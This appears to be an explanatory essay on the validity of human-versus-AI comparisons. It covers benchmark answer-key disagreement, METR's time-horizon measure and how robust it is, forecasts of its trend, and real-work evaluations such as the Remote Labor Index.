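Even a well-chosen benchmark needs an answer key, and on subjective questions people often disagree with it. The people whom Ying and colleagues surveyed on nine benchmarks agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average. They rated possible answers on a scale from 0 to 100, giving 2,685 responses to 30 items from each benchmark. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions and 72% on what is morally permissible, but only 45% on whether a remark is supportive. (With about 300 responses per benchmark, the last figure is not clearly below the 50% that guessing would give.)

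One of the remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The answer key lists it as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. Unlike the SuperGLUE items whose listed answers are plainly wrong, this one may have no single correct answer.

The meaning of an "above human" score on such a key depends on how people's disagreements with the key are spread across the questions. Suppose there are two ten-question tests on which the average person agrees with the key 70% of the time. On the first, 70% of people agree with the key on each question. On the second, everyone agrees with it on seven questions and nobody does on the other three. A model that always matches the key beats the average person by 30 percentage points on both tests. On the first, it has given the majority's answer every time, as a panel vote would. On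 the second, it has given three answers that no person would give, and its extra points show only that it has learned the key writer's opinions.

Responses to individual items can distinguish these cases, but an average score cannot. Ying and colleagues found items where most people leaned toward a different answer from the one in the answer key, as with the remark about art. They also found items on irony and fantasy where participants were confident in their answers but split between the two ends of the scale, so no single answer could match everyone's.

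### Claims about output

Defenders of human comparisons can accept much of this criticism and still reply that many claims do not depend on a shared trait. People trust a calculator's sums without asking whether it has an accountant's numerical ability. Similarly, a hospital that wants to know whether a system reads X-rays more accurately than its radiologists needs a fair sample of X-rays, a reliable way of marking the readings, and radiologists to compare with. It does not need to estimate a trait that the system and the radiologists share, so a failure of measurement invariance does not undermine this kind of claim about output.

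This is a good reply as long as the sample covers the work in question. Problems arise when someone uses a test result to predict performance on tasks the test left out, because examiners rely on links between skills in people that may not hold in a model. Sühr and colleagues warn that bar exam results encourage misplaced trust in AI, and mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The bar exam supplies the materials for its drafting tasks, so passing it does not show that a model can find real cases. But the Wyoming case does not show that the lawyers had relied on an exam score.

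Evaluators can fill this gap without settling whether models have human traits. They can test citations directly, or check across many models whether exam scores predict accuracy in practice. The second approach calibrates the test on models, which is close to what Sühr and colleagues recommend. They point out that researchers can rerun a model with the answers reordered or its training changed, which they can't do with a person. Choosing which models to calibrate on is harder, because one public leaderboard listed about 4,500, many of them variants of a few originals, and developers keep releasing new ones.

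### Rankings instead of scores

Another defence of benchmarks is that their rankings of models often hold up on new data even though the accuracy figures do not. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* describes a well-known example from 2019, in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

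This defence does not apply to comparisons with people. In the hypothetical example above, models with the same α and λ are ranked correctly, because among them a higher score always means a higher trait level. But a model that scored 77 would rank above a person who scored 75, even though the model's trait level would be 2.4 and the person's 2.5. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and people have been prepared very differently. Hardt's remedy for unequal preparation is to train every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. People can practise on those examples too, but they would still not have the same background as a model.

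Hardt does not extend the defence to people, and the essay accepts the critics' point that test scores are deceptive "especially when comparing humans and machines". It also says that the old stability of rankings does not carry over to benchmarks that combine many tasks, the usual kind for language models, because adding weak models can change the order at the top. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summarised Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

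Researchers can measure whether a model's lead over people holds on a new test, but they have to give the new test to people as well. Suppose that a model scores 96% and people score 94%, and that the model drops to 84% on a fresh set of questions. The model keeps its two-point lead if people drop to 82%, but trails by ten points if they stay at 94%.

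## The view that human comparisons are justified by what they track and predict

Some researchers use human performance to measure AI progress, rather than as a target for models to beat. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, devised by METR, a research non-profit. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Human time serves here as a measure of difficulty. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, but not that models and people share a trait, so a failure of measurement invariance does not automatically invalidate it. Anyone who forecasts from it also assumes that the trend in time horizons will continue.

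### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. A typical one-hour task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and the longest take about 30 hours.

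METR measures human times by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. A single very slow person therefore has less influence on the result. METR excludes failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations.

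Each model attempts every task several times, and a program scores the results. METR then fits a curve for each model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

In this equation, p is the model's probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, and the logarithm on the left is natural. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the human time doubles.

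Suppose α is 6 and β is 1. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log2(t) = 6 and the 50% horizon is 64 minutes. At 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is about 1.386, so log2(t) = 4.614 and the 80% horizon is about 24.5 minutes. On a 128-minute task, the same model would succeed 27% of the time.

Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a 64-minute horizon is not the time a model spends working. The model's chance of success also varies among hour-long tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

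The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fit a straight line to the points. The slope gives the time the horizon takes to double, which Kwa and colleagues found was about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The slope can be right even when the horizons are wrong. Suppose every human time should be twice as long. Then log2(t) rises by one for every task, the fitted α in the example goes from 6 to 7, and the horizon goes from 64 minutes to 128. Every other model's horizon doubles too, so all the points on the chart move up by the same distance and the doubling time stays the same.

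The level of METR's time horizon estimates depends heavily on whom it times. When Kwa and colleagues compared two groups fixing issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Even a tenfold error in the level, which is about 3.3 doublings, would shift a forecast by only about 23 months if horizons double every seven months.

The argument fails if the error depends on task length. Suppose two models came out 16 months apart, with true horizons of one hour and 16 hours for a typical professional. The horizon doubled four times, or once every four months. But if the 16-hour tasks went to stronger engineers, who finished them in eight hours, the chart would show only three doublings, one every 5.3 months, and progress would look slower than it was. If an expert instead overestimated the time needed for long tasks that nobody had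 timed, progress would look faster than it was.

The long-run trend is less sensitive to errors in the human task times than the recent trend. As METR points out, the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so a twofold error in the relative length of the shortest and longest tasks would change the doubling time by less than a tenth. The recent trend depends on the longest tasks, for which there are the least human data. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

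### How well the trend holds up

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29, varied the human times and recalculated everything that depends on them. The first two rows below come from that reanalysis, and the third comes from METR's change of task suite.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons | Effect on doubling time |
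|---|---|---|
| Shift human times by the typical spread between people | up or down by a factor of 2.3 | less than 10% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | up 28–47% | less than 10% |
| Use the larger task suite | from 57% lower to 55% higher, depending on the model | from 165 to 131 days, for models since 2023 |

So a reported horizon of ten hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours, while the doubling time hardly changes. ErnestScribbler could not test what would happen if stronger baseliners had taken the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. The reassuring result about doubling time therefore leaves out one of the few errors that could bend the trend line. The third row suggests that the choice of tasks matters at least as much as how people are timed.

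Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. They used results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. For 29% of those tasks, an expert set the human time because METR had no valid measurement. They replaced the straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty in METR's formula with a flexible curve common to all the models. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes three. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

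They also estimated each model's ability directly from the tasks it solved, without converting the result into minutes. After rescaling, these ability scores were almost identical to the horizons from METR's straight-line method. This supports using the chart to track models, since it seems to follow a real difference in ability. The units are less reliable, because a model in the flat region may have a published horizon of ten minutes without having a 50% chance of completing a ten-minute task.

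Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Exponential growth in capability is a separate claim. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this claim needs a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, and that no measure of AI capability has this property.

### Forecasting from the line

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Forecasters also use the line to check their expectations. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable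 arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. Horizons had not reached that length, and the post concludes that progress that year was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about 50 minutes, and the original forecast of a doubling every seven months would have taken it to six hours by November 2026. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The forecast correctly predicted that horizons would keep growing but greatly underestimated how fast, although the new tasks may explain part of the difference.

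A one-month horizon is 2.6 doublings away from 27 hours. Models would reach it around September 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or around June 2028 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. If the true horizon today were lower by a factor of 2.3, the September 2027 date would slip by only about four months, so uncertainty about the future growth rate matters more to a forecast than error in the human times.

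Past data do little to settle that rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to METR's results and finds that they describe the past equally well but give very different forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. METR notes that changing this one assumption can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

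### From benchmark tasks to real work

Unlike much real work, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. A defender of the trend can therefore accept that models perform worse on messy work and still argue that the trend holds there.

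Automatic scoring can also overstate a model's ability. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them. Reviewers read a sample of 15 submissions and found none that a project could accept without changes. Today's models are much better at programming, but tests still check only for the problems their writers thought of.

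By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation. Models did less well on work that calls for judgement. When they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of developers' recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from rewarding models for correct answers, which is harder when no program can check the answer. The trend on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on other tasks.

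AI companies' records of their own work offer a more direct test. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools. Citing the post, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Because success rates vary this much between tasks, a company's average depends on which tasks its researchers give the agents.

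A success rate of 46% on these tasks would suggest a 50% horizon of two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since they cover different models and OpenAI's human times are estimates. Human help also complicates the comparison, because METR's agents work without it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

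Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), similarly finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research, but that people remain involved and there has been "no significant end-to-end acceleration".

If performance on real work lags behind the benchmark by a constant factor of ten, it is only about a year behind at the current pace. A growing gap would be more damaging, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short period, and Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR.

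An 80% threshold is also harsh for everyday requests. METR had a person complete each of its original tasks at least once to confirm it was possible, but nobody does that for a request at work. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete only 80% of them.

### Judging the finished work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects that a client had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. It does not use human time. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

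This is much closer to what an employer wants to know, since the evaluators compare whole deliverables and do not have to assume that long tasks are the hard ones. But human parity may fall below 100%, so a score of 41.3% is not necessarily 41.3% of the way there. If two equally good professionals did every project and there were no ties, each would match or beat the other only half the time. If most competent work counted as good enough, a second professional might score above 90%. To find the parity score, the evaluators would have to commission a second professional and judge that work in the same way.

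A percentage also cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep doubling as a time horizon can. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% shows rapid progress on these projects, but it cannot be used to predict when agents will complete a larger one.

### Comparing models with people's own success rates

People also fail long tasks, and only 286 of 558 human attempts on METR's original longer tasks succeeded. With a fixed 50% success threshold, people would have a limited time horizon too, and a model could overtake them without its horizon looking especially long. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post with a deliberately absurd title, proposes replacing the fixed threshold with people's success rate at each task length.

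A hypothetical case shows how such a number can arise. Let x be log2(t), and suppose the log odds of success are 4 − 0.6x for people and 6 − x for a model. These are equal at x = 5, so the model does better than people on tasks shorter than 32 minutes and worse on longer ones. If a better model has log odds of 6 − 0.7x, its 50% horizon is a little over six hours, but it stays ahead of people until x = 20, or about a million minutes. If its log odds fell at the same rate as people's, 0.6, it would stay ahead at every task length, and its horizon for outperforming people would be infinite.

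The proposal is closer to the ordinary meaning of "human-level" than a fixed 50% reliability threshold. It also corrects a real problem, since requiring the same reliability at every task length can understate progress towards human performance. But it relies on the weakest part of METR's human data. A baseliner who gives up because the pay is not worth another day's work has not shown that people cannot do the task, yet every such failure makes the model look better. According to the post's discussion, a stronger human baseline moves the estimated date of parity from early to late 2026. This is a small change to a forecast, but it matters a lot for any claim that models have already reached human level.

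### Tasks too long to time

Measuring longer horizons requires people to attempt longer tasks. Four attempts at each of 30 month-long tasks would take about 20,000 hours, eight times the total for Kwa and colleagues' study. At $100 an hour, the attempts would cost $2 million, and many would fail. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

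Estimating human times takes less effort than measuring them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses language models to estimate how long a researcher would need for each task, and acknowledges that there is no ground truth to check the estimates against. Nguyen and Fithian argue that even accurate times might not help, because difficulty for AI may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes.

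For projects that take months, it also becomes unclear what the human time refers to. Most such projects involve colleagues and a manager's feedback, but METR's tasks are for one person working alone. METR says its tasks cannot show whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback or someone who gets none.

One way around the problem is to keep the task the same and measure how much human time a better model saves. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison doesn't require anyone to complete a month-long project alone. However,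 the pilot used a single task with a measurable result, so it doesn't show how much time the newer model would save on work that is harder to score.
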